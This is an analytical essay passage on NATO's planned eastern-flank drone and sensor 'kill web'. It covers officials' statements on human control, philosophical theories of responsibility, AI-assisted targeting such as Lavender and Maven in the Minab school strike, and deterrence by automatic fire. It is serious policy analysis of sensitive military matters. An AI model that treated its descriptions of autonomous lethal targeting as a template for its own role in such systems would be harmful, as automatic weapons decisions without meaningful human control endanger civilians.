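TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* puts the network's length at 3,500 kilometres. A zone 30 kilometres deep along its full length would cover about 105,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Bulgaria. The planners may not want a continuous strip. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American lobby group, publishes a description of the EFDI as a distributed system of capabilities rather than a geographic line. But even a fraction of 105,000 square kilometres would contain villages and busy roads, and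 no government could fence it off in peacetime the way it could fence off the two-kilometre strip at the hypothetical border post.

### What the trials tested

NATO has run a series of trials called Task Force X, in which companies bring equipment for soldiers to try. *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that German troops in Lithuania used uncrewed ground vehicles and counter-drone equipment in September 2025. A trial in Finland that December focused on connectivity. In May 2026, Latvian soldiers tried ground vehicles during the Crystal Arrow exercise.

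Welt am Sonntag reported test programmes in Poland and Romania too. The best-described one took place in Romania in late 2026. UA.News' *NATO develops data network for striking targets on eastern flank* reports that three radars from different manufacturers fed a single national air picture within four days, without any changes to the equipment. A team of five did the work, according to myportal.gr. One of the radars was built to trace enemy artillery fire, and its data can now help find drones. A counter-drone crew may therefore soon depend on a radar whose behaviour and errors they have never had to learn.

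*Forging the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line* (Blanco, 2026) describes soldiers in Poland trying a rifle sight that helps them hit drones, and an American artillery battalion that was trying to use a language model to find blind spots in its plans. In both cases the software helps a person who still fires the weapon or approves the plan. *U.S. Army air defenders in Europe talk the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative* (Watkins, 2026) reports that the US Army tested a drone interceptor called IonStrike at an undisclosed place in Europe in February 2026, partly to see how it worked with existing fire-control systems.

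These trials tested vehicles, interceptors and connections. Using a sensor in one country to trigger a weapon in another would be a much bigger step, and officials have so far described it as an aim.

### What officials have said about the human decision

The table gives each official's own words, with the mode of engagement they would allow if taken literally.

| Speaker | Words | What they would allow |
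|---|---|---|
| Donahue, July 2025 | Wants everything "optionally manned" | Any mode; the words concern crews, not decisions |
| Lowin, January 2026 | Lethal decisions will "always be under human responsibility" | Any mode, as long as someone answers for the result |
| Gent, May 2026 | Sensors should "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries" | Any mode, depending on what happens between sensor and weapon |
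| Rosenberg, July 2026 | Lists "autonomy authorities" among the remaining gaps | Undecided |
| Schiff, August 2026 | "The humans are deciding what the drone does" | Semi-automatic on the natural reading, but possibly more |
| Norrie, December 2026 | Wants "autonomous kill webs at scale" | Any mode with an operator at a control station |

Lowin's promise would be true even of a minefield, because the officer who orders soldiers to lay the mines is responsible for them. Taken literally, it adds nothing to what the states in the CCW's expert group agreed in 2019, which was that people remain responsible for what autonomous weapons do. He may well have meant more. AFP reports the phrase as his description of any decision to use lethal weapons, so perhaps he had in mind a person making each decision. But AFP also reports that sensors would activate the defences, and does not explain what the person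 would do between detection and activation.

Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data backbone for the US Army, came closest to promising that a human would choose each target. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a Politico report, says he wanted to automate the dull parts of flying, such as circling over a battlefield in search of targets, and leave the choice of target to a human. TechRadar says instead that human operators get the final say on whether a drone can strike. Antena 3's version fits the kind of control that Noel Sharkey thought could be acceptable, but TechRadar's could also describe the kind he rejected, in which a person only approves a target that the machine has selected.

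Both versions are also reporters' paraphrases. The words quoted directly from Schiff are looser, because they also cover a human who orders a drone to search a ten-kilometre square and destroy any tank it finds. A drone with that order is an autonomous weapon on the reading that the chair in Geneva gave in September 2026. Schiff's reason for automating the flying, that the army doesn't have a million pilots, also applies to choosing targets, because the army doesn't have a million people to do that.

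The officials don't strictly contradict one another, because Lowin was talking about the whole zone and Schiff about strike drones, and a network could contain both kinds of control. None of them was announcing a rule of engagement, and a commander may later want to use the software differently from how its product manager intends.

Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting head of US Army Europe and Africa, put more weight on automation in December 2026. *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank* (Adamowski, 2026) quotes his aim of "one kill web" across the flank. *US Army Working To Establish Data-Sharing ‘Kill Web’ Across NATO’s Eastern Flank* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com, reports that Norrie described satellites detecting a target, robots and tethered drones locating it, and strike drones destroying it, all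 run from a single control station. He also said AI had cut parts of the targeting process from days and weeks to minutes.

Brigadier General Stephen Carpenter, who commands the army's long-range artillery and missiles in Europe, told the same conference that his forces would have to deal with 1,500 targets a day. He said the building could not hold enough analysts to do it. Carpenter was talking about the analysis that comes before approval, when someone works out what each object is and why it matters. Approval alone would be manageable, since one officer spending 20 seconds on each target could get through all 1,500 in eight hours and twenty minutes. If software does the analysis, the officer depends on it for nearly everything she knows about the target.

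A proper check would still be feasible. At 20 minutes per target, checking 1,500 targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. A headquarters could assign 63 officers if it thought the checks were worthwhile, though it would need more when targets came in bursts.

### Allies with different rules

Brigadier General Chris Gent, who is responsible for transformation at Allied Land Command, said in Latvia in May 2026 that NATO countries differ in how far they allow autonomous sensors to fire weapons. He also described the aim of linking thousands of sensors and weapons so that one country's sensors could trigger another's weapons.

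Rosenberg described the same link more cautiously two months later. He said the first country passes on what it has found and the second engages the target "if necessary", which suggests that someone in the second country decides whether to engage. "Trigger" could also mean that, or it could mean that the weapon fires as soon as the data arrives.

The difference matters most where the allies' rules differ. Suppose one ally lets its guns fire at drones unless an officer objects, and its neighbour requires an officer to approve each shot. If the first ally's radar finds a drone and the neighbour's gun is nearest, the data appears on the screen of an officer, who must approve the shot. But if the neighbour's radar finds the drone and the first ally's gun is nearest, the gun may fire without anyone's approval. The neighbour's radar would then have helped to cause a shot that the neighbour's rule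 forbids its own guns to fire.

The neighbour could prevent this by attaching a condition to its data. Norrie says every nation will keep ownership and control of its own data, which could in principle include a right to stop others from using it for automatic fire. But such a condition would slow the network, and other allies would probably press the neighbour to drop it.

American policy won't settle the question of human control for every force involved. The Pentagon's directive, with its reviews and exemptions, applies to the Pentagon's own weapons, and Rosenberg expects the forces running the uncrewed zone to be largely Finnish, Polish, Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian, German and Dutch.

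Gent expected the allies to face the question first in peacetime, when a drone crosses the border and someone has to decide whether to shoot it down and consider where the wreckage might land. He said this had become very real in Latvia. Shortly before he spoke, a Ukrainian drone strike on an empty Baltic fuel depot had prompted a top-level resignation there, according to the headline of a report that Ruitenberg links to. So a drone arriving from the east may not be Russian. An officer with an hour's warning might find out whose it is, but radar data on its speed and course can't show that.

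National permissions may also change as tension rises. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says allies could extend the uncrewed zone eastwards before a crisis "as authorities change". Peacetime rules are therefore a poor guide to the rules that would apply when the zone was needed.

### How Ukraine divides the work

NATO officers often cite Ukraine as their model. Gent referred to press reports that Ukrainian forces had captured a position in April 2026 using only uncrewed systems. This doesn't mean that the machines chose what to attack, since pilots can direct an uncrewed assault from a cellar several kilometres away.

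According to Schiff, people on the ground still do most of the flying for both Ukraine and Russia, although some drones can fly themselves for short periods. Automation is most useful in the last part of an attack, because jamming often cuts the video link as the drone gets close. If the pilot has already marked a vehicle on the screen, software can keep steering the drone towards it. As with the Switchblade, this is still semi-automatic engagement, provided the software doesn't switch to another vehicle.

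Ukraine's arms industry is automating further. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs Brave1, the state platform for military innovation, said in spring 2026 that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were developing AI components for drones, missiles, radars and other systems. Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting interceptor drone, told Business Insider in May that it would gradually add AI to almost every stage of flight, including detecting and identifying targets, but that people would still make the final decision on what to strike. A company commander in Ukraine's Kraken regiment, call sign Grek, said the aim was to let people concentrate on tasks where human judgement matters most. Antena 3 relays all three accounts.

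Wild Hornets, like any manufacturer, has an interest in sounding careful when it talks to foreign journalists, but its claim is more believable because it also gave a military reason. Russia keeps changing its tactics, so operators have to notice the changes and adjust. That reason will hold only until software can adapt as well as they do. Some drones may already need less human control. TechRadar has reported battle tests near Kharkiv of drones that can track and destroy Russian Shahed attack drones autonomously. A Shahed has nobody aboard, so this is close to the accepted use of automated guns to shoot down missiles.

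Ukraine's Delta system, which combines drone video, intelligence and data on jamming into one picture, does roughly what NATO's backbone is supposed to do. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes 80 per cent of strike missions to "software-driven" drones and treats the software as the real fighting system. The figure doesn't measure autonomy, because a software-driven drone may still need a person to pick its target. Colonel Theodore Kleisner, who is responsible for integrating the EFDI's technology, says Ukraine's use of live data inspired the backbone, but that it is not a copy of Delta.

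NATO also can't assume the conditions of Ukraine's front line. A Latvian commander told Ruitenberg that no vehicles move in Ukraine's grey zone, the ground between the two armies, because "any movement is destroyed". Almost every civilian has fled that zone, so a moving vehicle there is probably military, whereas one near the Latvian border on an ordinary day is probably a bus or a farmer's vehicle. Treating movement as hostile, as Ukrainian crews do, would be disastrous in a NATO border zone before a war and dangerous in the first hours of one, when families would be driving away from the fighting.

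### What exists, and what it can be said to do

| Component | Status in December 2026 | Mode of engagement the public record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Battlegroups | In place | Depends on each army's existing weapons |
| Border sensors | Some installed; three radars linked in Romania | None on their own, since a sensor fires nothing |
| Data backbone | In development and under test | Could serve any of the three |
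| Drone interceptors | MEROPS deployed in Poland and Romania; IonStrike tested | Unclear |
| Air and missile defences | Older systems in service; common network planned | Semi-automatic or supervised for systems such as Patriot |
| Strike drones in the zone | Planned | Semi-automatic, on Schiff's account |
| Ground robots | Vehicles tested; anti-tank and anti-personnel robots required | Unclear |
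| Autonomous firing positions | On a planning template | Unclear |
| Minefields laid by machines | Required | Fully automatic if the victim sets off the mine |
| Larger stockpiles | Planned | None |

Poland is building bunkers and deploying counter-drone systems under its East Shield programme, and the Baltic states are positioning sensors along their defence line. NATO intends to connect these national projects. MEROPS, an American system that sends small drones to intercept other drones, reached Poland and Romania after Russian drones and balloons crossed the border in autumn 2025. According to Rosenberg, the US later used it to protect its forces in the Middle East.

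The only entry on Sawser's list that is clearly fully automatic relies on the oldest technology, mines. A person might closely supervise the machine that lays them, but if victims set them off, that control ends when the mines are armed. Sawser doesn't specify whether he wants victim-triggered mines or ones that a soldier detonates.

Other claims come only from leaked papers. In July 2026 the German tabloid BILD obtained internal documents that described a "Kill Web" from Finland to Romania and named Russia as the adversary, according to Stanciuc. Norrie has since used the phrase in public, which makes the leak more credible on that point but doesn't confirm the rest of the documents.

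The date has become more specific too. In January 2026, Lowin's interviewer reported that NATO wanted to implement the whole concept by the end of 2027, if possible. By December, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that an initial operational capability against drones was planned for 2027. This may be a first step towards the wider goal or an unannounced retreat from it. Either way, NATO would start with uncrewed targets, for which automatic fire is easiest to justify, although smugglers' drones and stray Ukrainian ones would still need a person's attention.

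Harder cases may come soon. Norrie said the US Army had included his autonomous kill webs, which use strike drones, in its exercises for 2027. Observers there could ask whether the operator at the single control station chooses each target or only watches the machines choose.

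## Who is in control when a network finds, chooses and fires

Diplomats and lawyers mostly wrote their definitions of human control with one operator and one weapon in mind. In the network NATO plans for its eastern flank, one ally's sensor could find a target, shared software could choose it, and another ally's launcher could fire. The officer who approves the strike may then work in a different country and under different national rules from everyone who helped find the target.

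Suppose that at three in the morning a camera in Country A detects a long vehicle on a forest road near the frontier. Software that several allies share labels it a mobile missile launcher and offers it as a target to the nearest free battery, 60 kilometres away in Country B. An officer there approves the strike, but the vehicle is a timber lorry, and the rocket destroys it and kills the driver.

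### Where the weapon system begins and ends

The launcher in this example fires at whatever coordinates it receives, so it does not select targets. The software selects targets but applies no force, and the camera does neither. If the network fired without asking the officer, it would do everything an autonomous weapon does, but no single part would meet the definition, so a government that assessed each machine separately could claim to own no autonomous weapons.

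Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* warns against wording that would allow this. The phrase "an integrated combination" could suggest that one physical unit must contain every function, when in practice the functions "may be more dispersed". The December 2025 wording, "functionally integrated combination", avoids that suggestion. According to Varella's (2025) *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*, Australia was willing in May 2025 to leave "identify" out of the definition because a separate machine might do the identifying.

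This leaves open how far the combination extends. If the weapon system is everything connected to NATO's data backbone, it stretches from Finland to the Black Sea. A software update in any of eight countries would change the weapon, and limits on its area or hours of operation would constrain it very little.

A more workable boundary would include every component that can change which object gets hit, back to the last person who really decides. If the officer in Country B has her own evidence and enough time to refuse, the camera and software only inform her, and the weapon is the launcher. If she only passes on the software's choice, the weapon includes the camera, the software and the launcher. This boundary moves whenever someone changes a permission or doubles the officer's workload, which makes the system harder to certify.

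Certification is already a problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. Country B will have reviewed its launcher, but Country A probably never thought of its camera as a weapon, and perhaps neither country has reviewed the two together.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft University of Technology philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Their account of control applies no matter how many machines lie between a person and a strike.

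In 1998 the American philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two conditions. First, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic fails this condition if he knows he ought to help someone in danger outside but his phobia keeps him indoors. Second, the process must be the person's own, which requires her to see that her decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to her because of them. A victim of brainwashing fails this condition, but someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she chose to rely on the coin and can't blame it for the result.

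Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, meaning they think people can be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes. That suits a theory about machines, because a philosopher who thought responsibility needed a special human power to escape causes might conclude that handing any decision to a machine destroys responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both conditions to it.

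Their version of the first condition, tracking, requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. They take the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if it is true, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would still believe it in other situations where it was true. They illustrate it with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Its answers were right, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

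Tracking requires a system to act on the relevant facts as well as detect them. If a commander would call off a strike on learning that children were present, the system must detect the children and hold fire. It need not do this perfectly, and how reliable it must be depends on its purpose. The reasons it tracks can be those of designers, commanders or legislators as well as the operator's. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and a fence similarly separates people from a border gun.

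The second condition is tracing. A drunk driver can't control her car at the moment she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Her responsibility traces back to that choice. With a complex machine it may trace back to someone else entirely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, to meet both parts of a test:

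- she understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have;
- she understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

### The timber lorry, step by step

Suppose timber lorries use the forest road on winter nights, when the ground is frozen hard enough to carry them. Country A's border guards know this, and A's rules forbid a strike on the road until a patrol has checked it. The engineers trained the software on many pictures of launchers hidden in forests but very few pictures of lorries in forests.

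Tracking fails when the software labels the vehicle. It would have labelled a launcher correctly, but it gave a lorry the same label. One mistake doesn't prove that it has learned the wrong thing, as the wolf program did. The engineers could find out by showing it 1,000 timber lorries on forest roads. If it mislabels five, it may be reliable enough for some uses, but if it mislabels 600, it is reacting to long vehicles among trees.

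Tracking fails again when the data crosses the border. The network transmits a position, a label and a confidence score, but not A's rule about patrols. If A changed the rule, the network would behave the same way, so it isn't responding to A's reasons. It would respond to them if A could attach the rule to its data and the software then withheld the target until a patrol had reported.

The officer in Country B wants to destroy launchers and spare civilians. Her screen looks the same in both cases, so she would have approved either strike, and her good reasons had no effect on what the rocket hit. If a guard in Country A recognises the lorry just before the launch, he has no way to reach her. Both countries employ people who would have stopped the strike, but the network doesn't respond to any of them.

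For tracing, what matters is whether anyone passes both parts of the test.

| Person | Understands what the network can do? | Knows that others may hold them responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Border guard in A | Knows the road, but not that his pictures can lead to a strike | No |
| Software engineer | Knows that the software is weak on forest roads | No; assumes that officers check every target |
| Officer in B | Doesn't know about the weakness | Yes |
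| General who approved the link | Has seen only an overall accuracy figure | Yes |

Nobody in the table has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe almost this case. Programmers know the machine's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while commanders accept that duty but overestimate the machine because they lack training or experience. This leaves a gap even though no one intends any harm.

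The gap is fairly easy to close. Tracing would lead to the officer if her training had covered the weakness on forest roads, or to the general if he had read the engineers' test results and connected the software anyway.

### Is the account too abstract?

The requirement that a system respond "sufficiently" to the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people leaves engineers to decide how responsive it must be, which reasons count and whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. They say control depends on context and norms, so two people who disagree about what a weapon ought to do may also disagree about whether it is under control.

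A different weakness of tracing is that it may always be possible to name someone. A ministry could appoint a "responsible officer" for each network, have her sign a form and declare the condition met. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good answer, because signing a form doesn't mean that she understands the network. They also say that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to find a person to blame afterwards. But the condition's phrase "in a position to understand" weakens their answer. If the engineers' test report was on a server that the officer could have opened, a prosecutor might argue that she was in a position to understand the weakness it described, even though she had 20 seconds and no reason to look.

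The account also allows a person to be in full control of a terrible act. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what she wants and she knows what it is. It seems right to say that she is in control, since she is clearly culpable. So a treaty would still need separate rules about what people may do with weapons they control.

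Several philosophers have tried to make the account more usable. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio examine the tracking condition in cars that a driver can hand over to an autopilot. They compare tracking with a model of driving from traffic psychology and sort people's reasons by how closely each bears on what the car does, from a general plan for the journey to the intention to overtake now. A military network could use a similar order, from the law and national rules, through the commander's orders, to the officer's decision about one vehicle. Its designers would then have to specify which of these takes priority when they conflict.

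*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes between reasons that actually motivate a person and reasons that really count for or against an action. The officer's motivating reason was that she wanted to destroy a launcher, and a network that promptly obeyed her responded perfectly to that reason. But the vehicle was a lorry with a driver in it, which was a reason against firing even though she didn't know it. A network that responded to that kind of reason might hold fire despite her order, for instance if a second sensor had detected a load of logs. Designers may want that when the order rests on a mistake, but most commanders would be reluctant to buy a weapon that can override their orders.

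### Control through the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, thinks it is a mistake to look for control at the moment of firing. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners to show how much people decide before anyone touches a weapon.

Under NATO doctrine, member states' representatives first give political guidance and approve broad sets of targets. The commander turns the guidance into objectives and tasks. Staff then analyse possible targets, vet and validate them, and rank them by priority before matching each one with a suitable means, which need not be a weapon. Planning, execution and assessment follow. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

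*Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives a personal view rather than the organisation's, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Staff have already approved the target and estimated the risk to civilians as low. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies until the bomb is within range and presses the release when the computer suggests it. Satellite guidance then steers the bomb to the target. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and he does not gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis.

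If control means that the person who fires must understand the target, this ordinary mission may lack it, although no part of the mission is autonomous. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people at different stages, and that the organisation as a whole either has it or lacks it. She therefore wants the debate to focus more on "autonomous targeting" than on autonomous weapons. Software that helps analysts build a target list could matter more than software in a missile. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, drew a more permissive conclusion from the same doctrine. In his view, weapons that select targets without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, if states follow similar steps and people decide when and how to use the weapons in the conditions at the time.

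Several governments take a similar view. According to Varella, Germany told the 2025 consultation that people will mostly exercise control before a weapon selects and engages its target. France emphasised the development and programming of the system and the limits set for each mission, but added that some situations require more direct control during use. Human Rights Watch answered that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, because they have to weigh the civilian harm expected in the circumstances of that attack.

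Ekelhof's argument is persuasive for the compound, which stays in place while staff examine it for days. But nobody had validated the timber lorry, because nobody knew it existed until the camera found it. NATO uses a faster version of the same steps for such targets, with much less of the checking that makes the slower process reassuring. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that placing all the control in the planning stage is too permissive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control a weapon from far away and well in advance, but doubt that following today's procedures is enough. A commander would have to know, among other things, how the weapon would behave in this setting, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether her staff could switch it off at once.

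The danger of distributing control is that each person may assume somebody else has checked. The pilot trusts the planners, who trust the database. Ekelhof warns that new technology could cause an unacceptable loss of control if armed forces don't consider how it affects their decision-making. She also thinks it could increase control by giving people a better picture of the situation.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

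Andreas Matthias, a philosopher of technology, wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" that opens when machines learn and then act in ways their makers could not foresee. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the problem to weapons three years later. He considers who might be to blame when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and they can't predict what it will do after it has learned from experience. The commander sent it out but didn't make its choice. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a war is fought justly only if someone can be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

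One reply is that the commander knowingly takes a risk, like a man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park. He may not know whom it will bite, but he is to blame for letting it go. This argument works well for a weapon known for erratic behaviour, but it is less convincing for one that passed every test, because the commander had good grounds to trust it.

Other philosophers suggest that a commander could agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. That would at least make commanders more careful. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that responsibility without real control is unfair and hard to enforce in court. Sven Nyholm questions whether the machine acts alone. He describes people as supervisors who collaborate with it, and uses philosophical work on collaboration to decide who is responsible.

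A more radical reply is to accept that some deaths will be nobody's fault. When a well-built bridge collapses in an unprecedented storm, engineers don't always look for a culprit. Regulators could set a tolerable failure rate for weapons and hold manufacturers to it. The people who chose the rate would still have to defend it, perhaps to the family of the timber lorry's driver, who never agreed to the risk.

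Finally, a state can be responsible when no individual is. This helps with compensation, but responsibility is harder to establish when states share a network. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state that helps another to commit a wrongful act is responsible only if it knew the circumstances. Country A supplied the picture of the lorry, and its best defence would be that it didn't know what Country B would do with the picture. The rule therefore gives allies little incentive to find out how their partners will use the information they share.

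Sparrow's argument depends on a machine whose choices nobody could have foreseen. The strike on the lorry was foreseeable, since the engineer knew about the forest roads and the guards knew about the lorries, but their employers had never put the two facts together. Many errors in a network are likely to be foreseeable in this way, and better procedures can prevent them even if the philosophical problem remains unsolved.

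### Machines that recommend, people who approve

Armed forces already use software that proposes targets for people to approve. The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged a system called the Gospel, which helps its staff produce targets in Gaza quickly. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a more controversial system, Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake.

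The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. The software's existence is well established, but the quality of the checks is disputed, and the most detailed evidence comes from anonymous officers. If their accounts are right, those approvals did not give humans useful control, because checking that a target is a man can catch a woman selected by mistake but not a male civilian.

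The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is better documented in some respects, because officials have described an internal inquiry. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends targets and weapons. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude is only one part of the system.

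On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and that a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

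Officials told reporters that other safeguards had failed too. The order for an overwhelming attack on more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left little time to finalise the target list. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff, who never reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and there is no evidence that its software malfunctioned.

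This resembles the divided understanding in the table above. The staff knew they were responsible for the targets but overestimated the software. The company knew what its software didn't do, but regarded errors in the data as somebody else's job. The analysts who had seen the playground did not help choose the target. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers.

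Some people think AI has been blamed too much. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officials who said that people had supplied the outdated information. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The comparison is fair, and removing Maven would not have corrected the database. But the software also helped commanders strike at a pace that left people little time to check targets, and some of those people relied on it to check for them. Designing it for that job might have helped. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

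Nothing in the public record shows a machine deciding to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that people kept final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the strike had not crossed his company's red lines because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA reports. Both statements may well be true, and they establish that the engagement was semi-automatic, but they don't show that the person who made the call could have discovered the mistake. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite pictures with current ones.

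Approval alone therefore doesn't amount to control, and the two campaigns suggest different remedies. To decide whether a man on Lavender's list was a fighter, an officer would have needed independent evidence about him, which could take hours or days to collect. At Minab, one recent picture might have been enough.

Outsiders still can't trace the Minab decision to particular people. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, but its report isn't binding. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete months ago. In October, officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while Congress considered forcing its release.

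NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes. An allied officer who receives a target from such software has the same problem as the reviewers at Central Command, with the added difficulty that the record she needs to check may belong to another country.

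## Automatic response, deterrence and the risk of escalation

A slower check might have saved the school in Minab, but on a defended frontier, an attacker who expects the defenders to hesitate has more reason to attack. This is the main strategic argument for letting a network fire by itself. The main argument against it is that such a network can start a battle that no government wanted.

### Denial, punishment and hesitation

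NATO's planners have moved from threatening punishment to deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that an attack would fail. If Russian troops already held an Estonian town and Moscow was threatening nuclear war over it, NATO's 32 governments might well prefer to negotiate rather than carry out the threatened punishment. Denial avoids that choice by keeping the troops from taking the town, but the defences have to work on the first day.

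Rosenberg, the lead American planner, told Manea that Russia aimed for a fait accompli, a quick seizure that the other side must then reverse, in Georgia in 2008, in Crimea in 2014 and at the start of the 2022 invasion. Against NATO, he expects Russia to try to win before the allies can make a joint decision. Guns that can fire without such a decision seem to remove that opportunity.

A rough calculation shows how certain the response has to be. Suppose the attacker would gain G by taking the town and lose L if the guns fired in time to stop it, and let p be the attacker's own estimate of the chance that they will. The attack is a bad bet when pL is larger than (1 − p)G, which means:

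p > G / (G + L)

If the loss is four times the gain, any p above 20% deters the attacker. If the attacker cares so little about casualties that the loss counts for only a quarter of the gain, p has to exceed 80%. NATO probably has to plan for the second kind of attacker. Rosenberg warns against assuming that Russia will give up after losing a certain share of its forces, given that it has been losing more than 1,000 soldiers a day in Ukraine.

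If the attacker expects automatic guns to respond 99% of the time, and guns that need an officer's approval to respond 90% of the time, both kinds of gun deter both attackers. Requiring approval weakens deterrence only if the attacker thinks approval would fail more than one time in five. Leaders don't calculate this neatly, but once a response is likely enough to deter them, making it more certain adds little.

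### Throwing away the steering wheel

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain power by giving up its freedom to back down. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a reporter's account of a recent wargame, recalls a popular image of this, a game of chicken in which one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other has to swerve. A human veto preserves the freedom to back down, so an attacker may gamble that the officer who holds it will be frightened, unsure or unable to reach her superiors.

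A commitment to fire automatically works as a deterrent only if the attacker can see that the defender has given up the choice. An attacker across a border cannot see a software setting, and a gun looks the same in every mode. A government could announce that its guns fire automatically, but the attacker knows it could change the setting back the next morning.

Schelling also held that a threat needs an accompanying assurance. In this case, the guns will fire on an enemy who crosses the line but not on one who stays behind it. Automation strengthens the threat, but every error it makes weakens the assurance. If a gun fires at a patrol that stopped short of the line, the enemy may come to expect fire either way and then has no reason to hold back.

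The same article retells a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy programs his ships during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to run the American blockade. Moscow might have found this more convincing than a threat that Kennedy could withdraw. But Kennedy would have had to trust the machines to handle ambiguous cases. In the real blockade, one arose almost at once with the Soviet tanker Bucharest. Kennedy made good use of the discretion he would have lost by programming the ships, and the Navy let the tanker through.

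### What is established about Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", is the standard example of automatic retaliation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to Horowitz, most accounts suggest that on detecting a nuclear attack the system would notify the General Staff and look for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the order to strike the United States.

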